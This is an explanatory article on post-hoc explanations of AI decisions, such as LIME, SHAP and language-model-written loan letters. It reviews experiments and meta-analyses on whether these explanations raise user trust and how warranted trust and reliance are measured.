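# Effects of post-hoc explanations on user trust in AI decisions

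## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what is trust in an AI decision?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an AI decision that a person or a second piece of software produces after the system has decided. Banks, hospitals and employers use systems whose calculations are too large for anyone to follow, so the explanation gives the people involved something shorter to read, such as a list of the factors that counted most or a paragraph of prose. Most methods only approximate the system's reasoning from its inputs and outputs, as Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) explain in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. The alternative to a post-hoc explanation is a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation, such as a small decision tree.

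Many designers and lawmakers expect explanations to make people trust AI decisions. Experiments have tested whether explanations have this effect, especially when a decision is unexpected, and whether the resulting trust is deserved.

### One refusal, three explanations

German Credit is a public dataset of loan applications from 1970s Germany that researchers use to test credit-scoring methods. One applicant asked for 5,096 Deutschmarks over 48 months. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, trained a model on 800 of the 1,000 applications and ran it on the rest. The model estimated a 70% probability that this applicant was a bad credit risk. Their cut-off for refusing a loan was 25%, so in their exercise the applicant got no loan.

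A procedural explanation describes how the system reaches decisions in general. Here, the lender could explain roughly that the system is a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, and that it learned from past applications which features go with bad credit risk. The explanation would also state that the system does not use age, sex or foreign-worker status and refuses anyone whose predicted risk is 25% or more. The lender could give every applicant the same text and print it before anyone applied.

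A local explanation concerns one output. Van den Bulck and colleagues made theirs with SHAP, a widely used method that gives each feature of a case a weight for its effect on the prediction. The three largest weights belonged to the length of the loan and the balance of the checking account (under 200 Deutschmarks), which both pushed towards refusal, and the credit history, which pushed towards approval. The weights are numbers such as +0.135. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) gives a fuller list in a constructed example, where negative numbers count against the applicant: credit score of 580, −0.35; income of $28,000, −0.25; debt of $10,000, −0.15; length of employment, +0.10.

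Few applicants can do much with such a list, so lenders and researchers have begun using language models to turn it into prose. For the German applicant, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 the applicant's details, the averages among accepted applicants, the 70% figure and the three top weights. They asked for no more than 250 words. The letter names the 48-month term as the strongest factor and calls it "dramatically longer" than the average of about 18 months among approved applicants. It also says that a low balance "signals limited financial cushion" and advises the applicant to ask for a shorter loan.

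Van den Bulck and colleagues scored this letter as fully faithful because its values, directions and ranking all match the SHAP weights. But the score covers only agreement with the weights, which are themselves a summary of the forest, and the language model had no access to the forest itself. The language model added the idea of a financial cushion to explain why a low balance should matter; it did not come from the weights. The weights also don't establish that an 18-month loan would have been approved. The applicant can't tell which sentences are based on the lender's system and which on general knowledge about lending. This letter is a good case, because the language model was given the weights. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) reports that language models generally guess the weights poorly when they don't receive them, and *Accurate Ensembles,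 Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that fluent prose can make a groundless reason more persuasive than the correct one.

### Fitting a simple model around one case

The gap between an explanation and the system opens earlier than the prose, in the weights. The method that shows this most plainly is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME makes altered copies of the case, obtains the system's output for each copy, and fits a simple model to those outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few features. Copies close to the original count for more. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

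Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the system's output for the altered copy z, g(z) is the simple model's output and π(z) is the closeness of the copy to the original. A cap on the number of features keeps g short enough to read. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In an invented example, a lender's system assigns a risk of 70% to applicants who have both a long loan and a low balance, and 20% to everyone else. The cut-off is again 25%, so the system refuses an applicant with both features. Switching the two features on and off gives four versions of this applicant's case, and each change halves a version's closeness to the original.

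| Version of the case | System's risk | Closeness | Simple model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long loan, low balance (the applicant) | 70% | 1 | 64% |
| Long loan, healthy balance | 20% | 0.5 | 31% |
| Short loan, low balance | 20% | 0.5 | 31% |
| Short loan, healthy balance | 20% | 0.25 | −2% |

The best-fitting weighted sum starts at −2 and adds 33 points for the long loan and 33 for the low balance. It correctly lists what mattered but doesn't reliably predict what the system would do next. If an applicant shortens the loan and changes nothing else, the sum gives 31%, a second refusal, whereas the system would compute 20% and approve. No weighted sum of the two features can express a rule that applies only when both are present.

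The result also depends on how closeness is defined. If each change cuts closeness to a tenth of its previous value, the two weights rise to 45 points and the estimate for the shorter loan drops to 24%, which is an approval. The lender's system is the same in both calculations. SHAP averages a feature's contribution over all combinations of the other features. With an applicant who has a short loan and a healthy balance as the baseline, it would assign 25 points to each factor. Those add up to the 50-point difference but don't show that either change alone would have brought approval. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have altered the decision, so it would show the applicant this, though not the rule behind the decision.

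Real cases have too many features for anyone to list every version, so LIME samples versions at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in the weights. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves noted that if a system behaves very irregularly even close to the case, a faithful explanation of this kind may not exist.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. It matters legally because US lenders who turn down an applicant must state their "principal reasons", and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read the rules as requiring reasons that match the real basis of the decision. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that post-hoc explanations can't be completely faithful, since one that was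 would equal the original model and make it redundant. Hatherley and colleagues accept that such explanations only approximate the model but argue that they still have value, because scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and a doctor who can predict how a system's output will change with its input understands something about it. The invented lender partly supports both positions, since its applicant learns which two factors counted but gets a wrong idea of how they worked.

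An explanation's faithfulness is also separate from the decision's correctness. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For example, a lender's explanation of a decision can be faithful or invented whether the decision was good or bad.

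### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is the attitude of expecting a system to do its task well in a situation where its failure could harm you. Trustworthiness is a property of the system. In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) call a system trustworthy for a person if it works properly in its context and the person would be justified in believing so. They give two examples in which trust doesn't match trustworthiness: a judge who has great faith in a racist risk-assessment system, and an elderly driver who is suspicious of a navigation system that works very well. The driver loses only some convenience, but the same suspicion towards a good diagnostic system could seriously harm a patient.

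People can trust a good system for the wrong reasons, such as its polished interface. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) therefore calls trust "warranted" only if the system's actual trustworthiness causes it and it would fall if that trustworthiness fell.

Reliance is the behaviour of following an AI system's output, wholly or in part. It often accompanies trust but can occur without it. In interviews reported in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI systems but still turned to the AI, which was easier to reach and could not embarrass them. Agreement with a system is even weaker evidence of trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a person and a system may give the same answer because their judgements happen to overlap, so the person may not have relied on the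 system at all.

Some philosophers define trust as reliance with little or no monitoring, an account that Ferrario and Loi (2022) build on in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*. By that definition, a loan officer who follows the system's advice but checks every file relies on it without fully trusting it. Most experiments measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing choices, and a result about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

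### The person judged and the person who decides

The applicant in the loan example is a decision subject, the person about whom the system decides. A loan officer who receives the 70% figure as advice and makes the final choice is the decision-maker. Jacovi and colleagues use credit scoring to show that the two face different risks. The officer stands to lose if a borrower defaults, while the applicant stands to lose if the lender refuses a loan he or she deserves.

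Their powers differ too. The officer can overrule the system and often sees enough cases to notice a pattern. The applicant usually sees one case and can accept the decision, contest it or go elsewhere. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) notes that contesting a decision is hard for decision subjects when the decision-maker has no incentive to take their side. In experiments with decision subjects, researchers therefore mostly test whether an explanation makes a decision acceptable, while in experiments with decision-makers they can test whether it leads to better decisions. By the first measure, an explanation could succeed by calming an applicant whom the lender has treated wrongly.

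The two kinds of trust can conflict. Ferrario and Loi observe that when members of the public trust a doctor who works with an AI system, they are trusting the doctor not to trust the system completely.

### The explainability-trust hypothesis

Much of the technical literature assumes that explanations raise trust. Kästner and colleagues collected a dozen statements of this assumption and named it the explainability-trust hypothesis: "Explainability is a suitable means for facilitating trust in a stakeholder." The reasoning is that people have a reason to trust a system if they see how it reached its output and find that the explanation fits their idea of a good decision.

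Kästner and colleagues list ways an explanation can fail to increase trust. The person may already trust the system as much as possible, or may not understand the explanation. The explanation may also reveal a fault, in which case trust should go down.

That last possibility is not a malfunction, because an explanation can show that an output is wrong as well as that it is right. The hypothesis mentions only the reassuring use. Ribeiro and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the other with a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Anyone who trusted the classifier because of its score now had good reason to stop.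 Yet the same paper describes explanations in general as a way of getting people to trust machine learning. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, see this emphasis throughout the field, with researchers worrying more about people who reject good advice than about people who accept bad advice.

### Four cases

An explanation should preserve trust only if the decision is right, meaning that it meets the standard the system should be applying. Trust is at risk only when the decision differs from what the person expected, which can happen whether or not the decision is right.

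| | The decision is right | The decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | Keeping trust is good. Nothing threatens it, and an explanation has little to add. | Keeping trust is harmful. Nothing threatens it, and the person has no reason to look for an error. |
| **Unexpected** | Keeping trust is good. Surprise threatens it, and an explanation may save it. | Keeping trust is harmful. Surprise is a useful warning, which an explanation may confirm or quiet. |

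"Trust" in the table means trust in the particular decision. Trust in the system as a whole should change more slowly, since a system that errs once in a hundred cases may still be largely trustworthy. For the same reason, no general level of trust is correct in all four cases. Visser and colleagues note that lowering people's trust across the board would reduce their reliance on right outputs as well as wrong ones. People instead need to be able to recognise when they should not rely on an output.

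One decision can also fall into different rows for different people. Suppose the German applicant would have repaid the loan. The applicant expected approval, so the refusal is a surprise and there is a motive to question it. The loan officer has always been wary of 48-month terms and finds the refusal unremarkable. The officer reads that the term was the strongest factor and signs. Because the applicant never receives the money, the officer will never see a repayment record showing that the refusal was a mistake.

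## Do explanations raise trust on average, and how is deserved trust measured?

Explainability and trust are weakly correlated. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between the explainability of AI systems and users' trust in them. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.174 to 0.218, so the correlation is unlikely to be due to sampling error. But differences in explainability account for only about 4% of the differences in trust (0.196 squared). Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in their abstract and weak in the paper itself, and weak seems more accurate.

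The studies' results also vary more than chance would explain. I², the share of this variation that sampling error can't explain, is 78%. Atf and Lewis estimate the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between roughly 0.01 and 0.38. A lender who adds explanations to a new system could therefore see almost no change in applicants' trust or a clear rise. It is also somewhat unclear what went into the average, since 30 of the 90 studies measured trust qualitatively and it isn't obvious how to turn such answers into a correlation.

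### Do decisions improve as well?

If explanations raised trust by showing people when a system is right, they should also improve people's decisions. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled 27 articles on experiments in which people chose between two options, such as approving or refusing. People who had AI advice with explanations outperformed people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations. Their advantage over people who had AI advice alone was only 0.09 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16, I² = 50%), so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice.

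Even 0.09 may overstate the effect. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based on faults such as unclear random assignment. The effect was 0.05 in the low-risk studies, which is not significantly different from zero, and 0.28 in the high-risk ones. It did not differ significantly between explanations that used feature weights, counterfactuals or examples of similar cases.

A correlation of 0.196 is roughly equivalent to a difference in trust of 0.4 standard deviations between two equal groups, one with explanations and one without. That is more than four times Haag's figure for performance. The two meta-analyses cover different studies, so the ratio is only suggestive, but we would expect it if explanations persuade people more than they inform them.

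Newer evidence on generative AI seems more favorable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code 420 papers containing 1,955 effect sizes. People working with generative AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, and the gain was larger where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). However, this compares separate sets of experiments, which may also differ in their tasks, participants and systems. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and heterogeneity is high (I² of about 93%). Because the baseline is people working without AI, the analysis also can't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice, whereas Haag's comparison can.

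In the experiments that also tested the AI by itself, they found that people and AI together did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. This result bears more directly on trust, because people who could reliably tell the system's right outputs from its wrong ones would not show such a loss.

### Experiments with trust scores

A rise in trust can be hard to interpret in individual experiments. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025), 213 people adjusted the settings of a simulated egg cooker, starting from values that an AI system recommended. Each person cooked three eggs without an explanation and then three with one, given as a bar chart, a set of rules or a short text. The average score on a trust questionnaire rose from 58.6 to 61.2, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the three formats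 did not differ significantly.

Everyone cooked eggs without explanations first, so practice may have contributed to the rise in trust. The explanations also told people which settings to change, and the share of perfect eggs went from 29% to 54%. People who succeed more often have reason to trust the system more, even if they don't understand it any better. Scores on two of the questionnaire's six subscales did not rise significantly, including the one for understanding and predictability.

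Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, found a steeper rise in a loan-approval game. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.51 with a list of important features, 3.87 with a more detailed explanation and 4.22 when participants could ask the system questions. Only 15 people took part, spread over the four conditions, so one or two people with very high ratings could have shifted an average considerably.

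Other experiments have found no rise in trust. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes one in which some participants saw explanations of single predictions and others saw only the system's confidence scores. The explanations had no significant effect on trust. The comparison may matter, because a confidence score already gives people a reason to trust one prediction more than another.

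### What people report and what they do

Trust questionnaires ask people how much they agree with a series of statements, such as "I can count on it to be correct all the time" in Sunny's questionnaire. Participants who know that a system is right 90% of the time should disagree with this statement, and they will then get a lower trust score than participants who wrongly think the system is infallible. The score measures how much people trust a system, but researchers need other information to judge whether that level of trust is warranted.

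A single score can also hide a useful mixture of trust and distrust. Visser and colleagues draw on psychological research that treats the two as separate dimensions. A person can expect good results from a system and still watch it closely, but a scale that runs from distrust to trust can only place that person somewhere in the middle. Participants in the egg experiment also had little at risk, since a spoiled egg was only simulated, and it is unclear how well their answers would apply to a patient or a borrower.

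Behavioural measures record people's choices, so they don't depend on people reporting their own feelings accurately. Of the 22 experimental papers that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews, eight report how often people agree with the AI and eight report how often they change their minds after seeing its advice. But these measures too can rise whether people's decisions get better or worse. If a loan officer starts to agree with the system in 80% of cases instead of 60%, the additional agreements may be good decisions, bad ones or both.

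Questionnaires and behavioural measures of trust can give conflicting results. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Gaube and colleagues (2021) in which clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice but still relied on it. Researchers using only a questionnaire could have concluded that these clinicians were safe from bad advice, while those measuring only behaviour could have concluded that the clinicians trusted the system. A doctor may follow advice without much trust because checking it takes time or because they have no better idea.

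### Accepting right outputs and wrong ones

Two proportions show whether reliance is going to the right outputs. H is the share of right outputs that people accept, and F is the share of wrong outputs that they accept:

H = right outputs accepted ÷ all right outputs

F = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

The difference, H − F, measures discrimination, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. It equals 1 for someone who accepts every right output and rejects every wrong one, and 0 for someone who accepts everything, rejects everything, or decides by coin toss. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* calls F over-reliance and 1 − H under-reliance.

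In a hypothetical example, a loan officer reviews 100 AI recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. A second, equally able officer reviews the same recommendations with explanations attached. An officer who rejects a recommendation makes the opposite decision on the loan.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trust score (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Right recommendations accepted | 48 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
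| Wrong recommendations accepted | 5 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| H | 60% | 75% |
| F | 25% | 40% |
| H − F | 35 points | 35 points |
| Correct final decisions | 63 of 100 | 72 of 100 |

The explanations raised trust and reliance, but H and F both rose by 15 points, so the second officer is no better at telling good recommendations from bad and accepts three more wrong ones.

Final decisions still improve, from 63 correct to 72, so the explanations would look successful in an experiment that measured only accuracy. But the improvement comes entirely from deferring more often to a system that is usually right. An officer who approved every recommendation unread would get 80 correct. If the system were right only half the time, the same changes in H and F would leave accuracy at 67.5%, the same as without explanations. If the system deteriorated further, the explanations would lower accuracy when a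 human reviewer is most needed.

Kraft and colleagues observed a similar pattern among professionals. Eight sleep specialists marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings. They first worked alone, then revised their marks after seeing an AI system's suggestions. The specialists found 69% of the arousals identified by a consensus of human annotators when working alone, and 84% after the AI-assisted review. But the share of their marks that were correct fell from 51% to 44%. The F1 score, which combines the two percentages, was 0.57 both before and after. Kraft and colleagues concluded that the specialists, on average, could not reliably tell the system's correct suggestions from its incorrect ones.

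Those percentages pool reviews with and without explanations, so they don't isolate the effect of the explanations. The specialists did generally add more marks when the suggestions came with explanations, and seven of the eight were willing to adopt the system with few or no changes. The results also depend on which outputs are counted as wrong, and nobody can calculate H or F until that is settled. Judged against the clinical labels used to train the system, specialists with AI help did better than those without it, and explained suggestions led to better results than unexplained ones at the review stage.

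Because H and F also count cases where the person and the system happen to agree, most researchers in this area now ask people to decide before seeing the advice and let them revise their decision afterwards. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found this procedure in 20 of its 22 papers. The procedure allows two finer measures, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. The first is how often people switch to the system's answer when they began wrong and the system was right, and the second is how often they keep their own answer when they began right and the system was wrong. An explanation that raises the first measure but lowers the second has made people more likely to follow the advice whether or not it is right.

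The results are modest by these stricter standards. In the same review, several experiments with feature-based or example-based explanations found no effect on appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Interventions that made people think harder about the advice worked better. But in 20 of the 22 papers, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers, who may have lacked the knowledge to check an explanation.

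An individual's F is also hard to estimate in practice. A participant who sees 20 outputs from a system that is right 95% of the time will see one error, far too few for a steady estimate. Adding errors solves this but gives participants a worse system than the one they would use at work, which may make them warier.

### Changing the system to see whether trust follows

H − F concerns single outputs. Trust in the system as a whole is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing this by making the system better or worse and observing whether trust changes with it.

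To run the test, a researcher has to specify what people are trusting the system to do, because a system can deserve trust for its accuracy but not for its fairness. They then prepare a better and a worse version that differ in this respect but share an interface and presentation. People use one or both versions and report their trust. If they trust the worse version just as much, something other than quality is sustaining their trust, such as a confident tone or a well-known brand.

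Testing an explanation requires four conditions, with a better and a worse version of the system each shown with and without the explanation. The explanation helps if it widens the gap in trust between the two versions. If it raises trust in both equally, it has made the system more persuasive without making people better at judging its quality.

Sunny's loan game had most of these elements. Every participant used one system with an accuracy of about 90% and another, trained on partly randomised data, with an accuracy of about 65%. But Sunny averages the results for each type of explanation across both systems, so the averages can't show whether interactive explanations raised trust in the good system, the bad one or both. Sunny remarks that people were more accepting of the bad system when they could interpret or challenge its reasoning. This is worrying, but a study of 15 participants is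 only weak evidence for it.

The causal test shows whether trust moves in the right direction. It doesn't show whether trust ends up at the right level. Suppose that researchers ask people how many of a system's next 100 decisions will be right, and get these invented answers:

| | Actual accuracy | Expected accuracy without explanations | Expected accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better system | 90% | 84% | 97% |
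| Worse system | 65% | 78% | 85% |
| Difference | 25 points | 6 points | 12 points |

Both groups pass the test, since both expect more of the better system. Measured by the difference between people's expectations of the two systems, explanations doubled their sensitivity to quality. Yet people overrate the worse system by 20 points with explanations, compared with 13 points without them. If loan officers stop checking files once they expect a system to be right at least 80% of the time, they would check the worse system's files without explanations but not with them.

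Researchers can catch this error only if they measure trust in the same units as quality. On a five-point agreement scale, no score is correct for a system that is right 65% of the time, so researchers can't call a 3.5 too high or too low. If users instead estimate the system's accuracy, researchers can compare that estimate with the real figure.

Knowing exactly how often a system is right does not prevent a user from accepting its individual mistakes. An officer who accepts every recommendation because they know the system is right 90% of the time will also accept all of its mistakes.

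## Does an explanation preserve trust when the outcome is not what people expected?

Some experiments have found that an explanation protects people's trust when a system gives them a worse result than they expected. Others, including the largest, have found no such effect. The idea goes back to a grading experiment in *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016). Learners on an online course who got a disappointing grade seemed to trust the system more if they read how it calculated grades, but not if they also saw the raw data.

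### Three ways to explain a grade

Kizilcec took the idea from a university class in which several teaching assistants marked the homework, some more harshly than others. Students with harsh markers were upset. The instructor told them that a statistical adjustment would make the grades fair, and they calmed down. When the instructor then announced the original grades along with the adjusted ones, they were upset again.

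Kizilcec recreated these stages on Coursera, a platform for online courses. Learners wrote an essay and graded it themselves, and several classmates graded it too. Courses traditionally take the mean or median of such peer grades, but some classmates are generous and others careless. This course used an algorithm that estimated each grader's bias and accuracy and adjusted the grades to compensate. All 103 learners in the analysis received an adjusted grade, and chance decided which explanation came with it:

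- At the low level of transparency, 39 learners read one sentence: "Your computed grade is X, which is the grade you received from your peers."
- At the medium level, 34 learners read that the algorithm had taken their classmates' grades and "adjusted for their bias and accuracy in grading". The text named the technique, expectation maximization, which alternates between estimating the true grades and estimating the graders' biases until the two fit together. It added that the adjustment allowed for easy and harsh graders.
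- At the high level, 30 learners read the medium text and also saw each classmate's original grade and how the algorithm had changed it.

The medium text is a procedural explanation, since everyone read the same words and only the grade differed. The high level adds information about the learner's own case.

On the same web page, learners rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade them fairly. Kizilcec averaged the four answers into a trust index from 0 to 6. Kizilcec treated the grade learners had given themselves as the grade they expected. If it was more than two points above the grade they received, this counted as an expectation violation, a gap between the output a person expected and the one they got.

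| Level of transparency | Trust after a lower grade than expected | Trust after a grade about as expected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.02 | 4.18 | 1.16 |
| Medium | 3.72 | 3.70 | −0.02 |
| High | 2.77 | 3.89 | 1.12 |

With the one-sentence text, disappointed learners trusted the system much less than satisfied ones. The gap disappeared with the procedural explanation and returned with the raw grades. With the one-sentence text and the raw grades, trust was also lower the further the grade fell short of the learner's own (correlations of −0.59 and −0.55, respectively). With the procedural explanation, trust was unrelated to the size of the shortfall.

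The gap in trust between disappointed and satisfied learners closed from both sides. Trust was 0.70 points higher among disappointed learners at medium transparency than at low transparency, and 0.48 points lower among satisfied ones. If only the disappointed learners' trust had changed, a gap of 0.46 would have remained. The usual summary, that an explanation rescues trust, leaves out the drop among satisfied learners. Averaged over the two groups, trust rose only from 3.60 to 3.71, and Kizilcec found no significant overall effect of transparency.

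The fall in trust among satisfied learners may be due to the low-level sentence, which misleadingly described an adjusted grade as the grade from the learner's peers. Satisfied learners who read it reported the highest trust in the experiment. Those who read the medium text learned that their classmates' grading had needed correction, which is a reasonable ground for trusting it a little less. Kizilcec instead concluded that satisfied learners' attitudes did not vary with transparency. In line with dual-process theories of attitude change, Kizilcec suggested that people read such texts less closely when they have no surprise to explain.

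### Why a fair procedure might soften bad news

Kizilcec predicted the pattern from research on procedural justice, the perceived fairness of the process behind a decision. Psychologists began to study it after finding that people may call the same outcome fair or unfair depending on how it was reached (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019, *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*). Even someone who loses can accept the result if the procedure seems just. In studies of layoffs, for example, employees thought the decisions were fairer when the company explained how it had made them.

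On this account, a learner who gets a low grade suspects that a harsh classmate is to blame. The procedural explanation describes a correction for harsh graders, so the learner no longer has the same reason to think the grade is unfair.

Kizilcec suggests two possible reasons why showing the raw grades would undo the explanation's effect on trust. The extra numbers may have confused people, since learners at the high transparency level reported understanding the system less well than those at the medium level. Or the numbers may have drawn attention away from the procedure and back to the disappointing result. A learner who sees that one classmate gave a much higher grade than the final one has a new reason to object, even if the adjustment was sound.

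Lee and colleagues had 71 people, in 23 groups, divide goods using an algorithm designed to make fair allocations. Participants first read about the algorithm's rules, then saw a table of everyone's preferences and results. The rules alone did not make the division seem fairer. The table had mixed effects. One woman had wondered if she got so many items because of her sex, and was reassured to learn that the other person had wanted only certain things. But some people who had been content with their share became less content when they saw that others had done better by the algorithm's scoring.

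The table also led 12 participants to blame disappointing results on the preferences people had entered rather than on the algorithm. This may be correct when the algorithm works as described, but the operator of a bad algorithm would benefit from the same reaction. Lee and colleagues got more consistent results by letting groups discuss and change the allocation. Only 22% of the groups changed anything, but all the groups considered the allocation fair after having the chance to change it.

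Procedural justice in this sense means that people perceive a process as fair. Learners on the Coursera course could not inspect the adjustment, so they could judge only its description, and a university with a broken algorithm could show its students the same description.

### How solid is the grading experiment?

The reported effect sizes imply small groups, with about 20 disappointed learners reading the low-level text and about 15 seeing the raw grades. Kizilcec found that the gap between disappointed and satisfied learners varied with transparency (p = 0.035), but the paper has no separate test of whether the procedural explanation raised trust among the disappointed. Assuming that about half the medium group was disappointed, the published means and standard deviations give rough 95% confidence intervals of −0.1 to 1.5 for the 0.70-point rise among disappointed learners and −0.1 to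 1.1 for the 0.48-point fall among satisfied learners. Neither change is clearly distinguishable from zero by itself. Among disappointed learners, the 0.95-point difference between the medium and high levels has an interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.8, so the evidence that adding raw grades reduced trust is somewhat stronger than the evidence that explaining the procedure raised it.

The trust index is another problem, because one of its four questions asked how well people understood the grading. An explanation should raise that answer even if it doesn't change trust, and a two-point rise on this question would raise the index by half a point. Kizilcec justified averaging the four answers by showing that they were closely correlated, but correlated answers can still respond differently to an explanation. Separate results for each question would have shown whether the explanation affected trust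 or only understanding.

Besides explaining the calculation, the medium text told learners that the algorithm corrected for bias, which is a claim that the algorithm is fair. Kizilcec acknowledges that a positive reaction may depend on such a claim. The study had no condition that described the same calculation neutrally, with no mention of bias or harsh graders, so its results don't show how much of the effect came from knowing the procedure and how much from being told that it was fair.

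Kizilcec's experiment did not randomize which learners were disappointed by their grades. Learners who overrated their essays may differ from the others in confidence or ability. They probably also got lower grades on average, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of surprise from the effect of a low grade. Learners also rated their trust only once, after seeing the grade, so their initial level of trust is unknown.

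The experiment also doesn't show whether the trust was deserved. In earlier research that Kizilcec cites, 66% of median peer grades came within 10% of the instructor's grade. The algorithm belonged to a family of methods that are more accurate than the median, but some of the disappointed learners had presumably still written better essays than their grades suggested. They read the same procedural explanation as learners whose low grades were accurate, so it could not help them tell which group they were in. The raw grades might have helped, because a learner who sees that two classmates gave an essay 9 and a third gave it 3 has a reason to ask for another look. Lower trust at the high level could therefore have been confusion, resentment or a sensible reaction to seeing how much the graders disagreed.

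### Later tests with grades and allocations

The closest later test is in automated essay scoring, where software grades the essay directly. Conijn, Kahr and Snijders (2023), in *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems*, gave some students a general explanation of the system, others a statement of its accuracy and others nothing. Neither explanation affected trust, but the difference between the grade students had estimated for themselves and the grade from the system had a large influence on it. This supports Kizilcec's finding that disappointment reduces trust, but not the finding that a procedural explanation prevents the loss.

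Two studies of graders built on language models are more favourable to explanations. *The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports that students trusted an essay scorer more after learning how its SHAP explanations work. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), Orgill, Rice and colleagues told 81 programming students that their grader was about as accurate as human graders and judged the overall meaning of an answer, not keywords. They also gave the students accuracy figures for each question. A control group of 74 learned only that an AI was grading them. On a scale from −2 to 2, the informed students rated the grader's accuracy at 0.90 and the control group at 0.59. But the informed students were no more willing to let it grade them on a test, where a mistake could lower their marks, and their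 accuracy ratings may simply repeat what they had been told. Orgill and colleagues compared each group as a whole, so their result doesn't show whether the information increased trust among students who got an unwelcome grade.

The largest direct test of Kizilcec's pattern contradicted it. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, preregistered the prediction that a moderate amount of explanation would protect trust after a bad outcome, while too little or too much would not. They asked 929 people in Germany to imagine four situations in which an AI system allocated work tasks, working hours, garden plots or kindergarten places. Participants entered their preferences and got what they wanted in half of the cases. About a third saw no explanation, others read a short list of the factors involved, and the rest saw a technical description with a neural network diagram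 and a table of all participants' preferences.

Getting the preferred option raised trust strongly, but the explanations made no detectable difference, either overall or after a bad outcome. Esch and colleagues used Bayes factors, which express how much better the data fit a model with an effect than one without. The factor for the effect of explanations on trust after good and bad outcomes was close to zero, which is strong evidence against an effect. Bayes factors can overstate the evidence against an effect when researchers start with very broad assumptions about its size, and Esch and colleagues used their software's default assumptions. Still, a sample of 929 would probably be large enough to detect an effect as big as Kizilcec's, which was more than half a standard deviation.

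Three differences might explain the disagreement. The participants had nothing real to lose, whereas learners on the Coursera course needed their grades for a certificate. The participants also read the explanation before they learned the outcome, so they had no disappointment to make sense of while reading. Finally, the short explanation listed factors such as experience and preferred working style, without any claim about correcting bias. If such a claim was what reassured Kizilcec's learners, we would expect a list of factors alone to reassure people less.

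Esch and colleagues also varied whether people got what they wanted, not whether they got what they expected. The distinction matters for applicants who expect a refusal and get one. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) found that an unfavourable decision lowered people's ratings of an algorithm's fairness whatever they had thought of their own chances, so bad news can lower opinions of a system even when people expect it. High transparency did not significantly reduce this effect, but it lowered fairness ratings further when the algorithm treated groups unequally. Transparency should have that effect if people are to trust only systems that deserve it.

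### Better than expected

Kizilcec could not study pleasant surprises because too few learners underrated their own essays. Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied them in *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, using a dating site they had invented. They told 227 single people in the United States that the site normally found five "Top Picks" for each user. Participants answered questions about themselves and then saw two, five or ten picks, along with a detailed explanation of the matching algorithm, a concise one or none. These combinations made nine conditions of about 25 people each.

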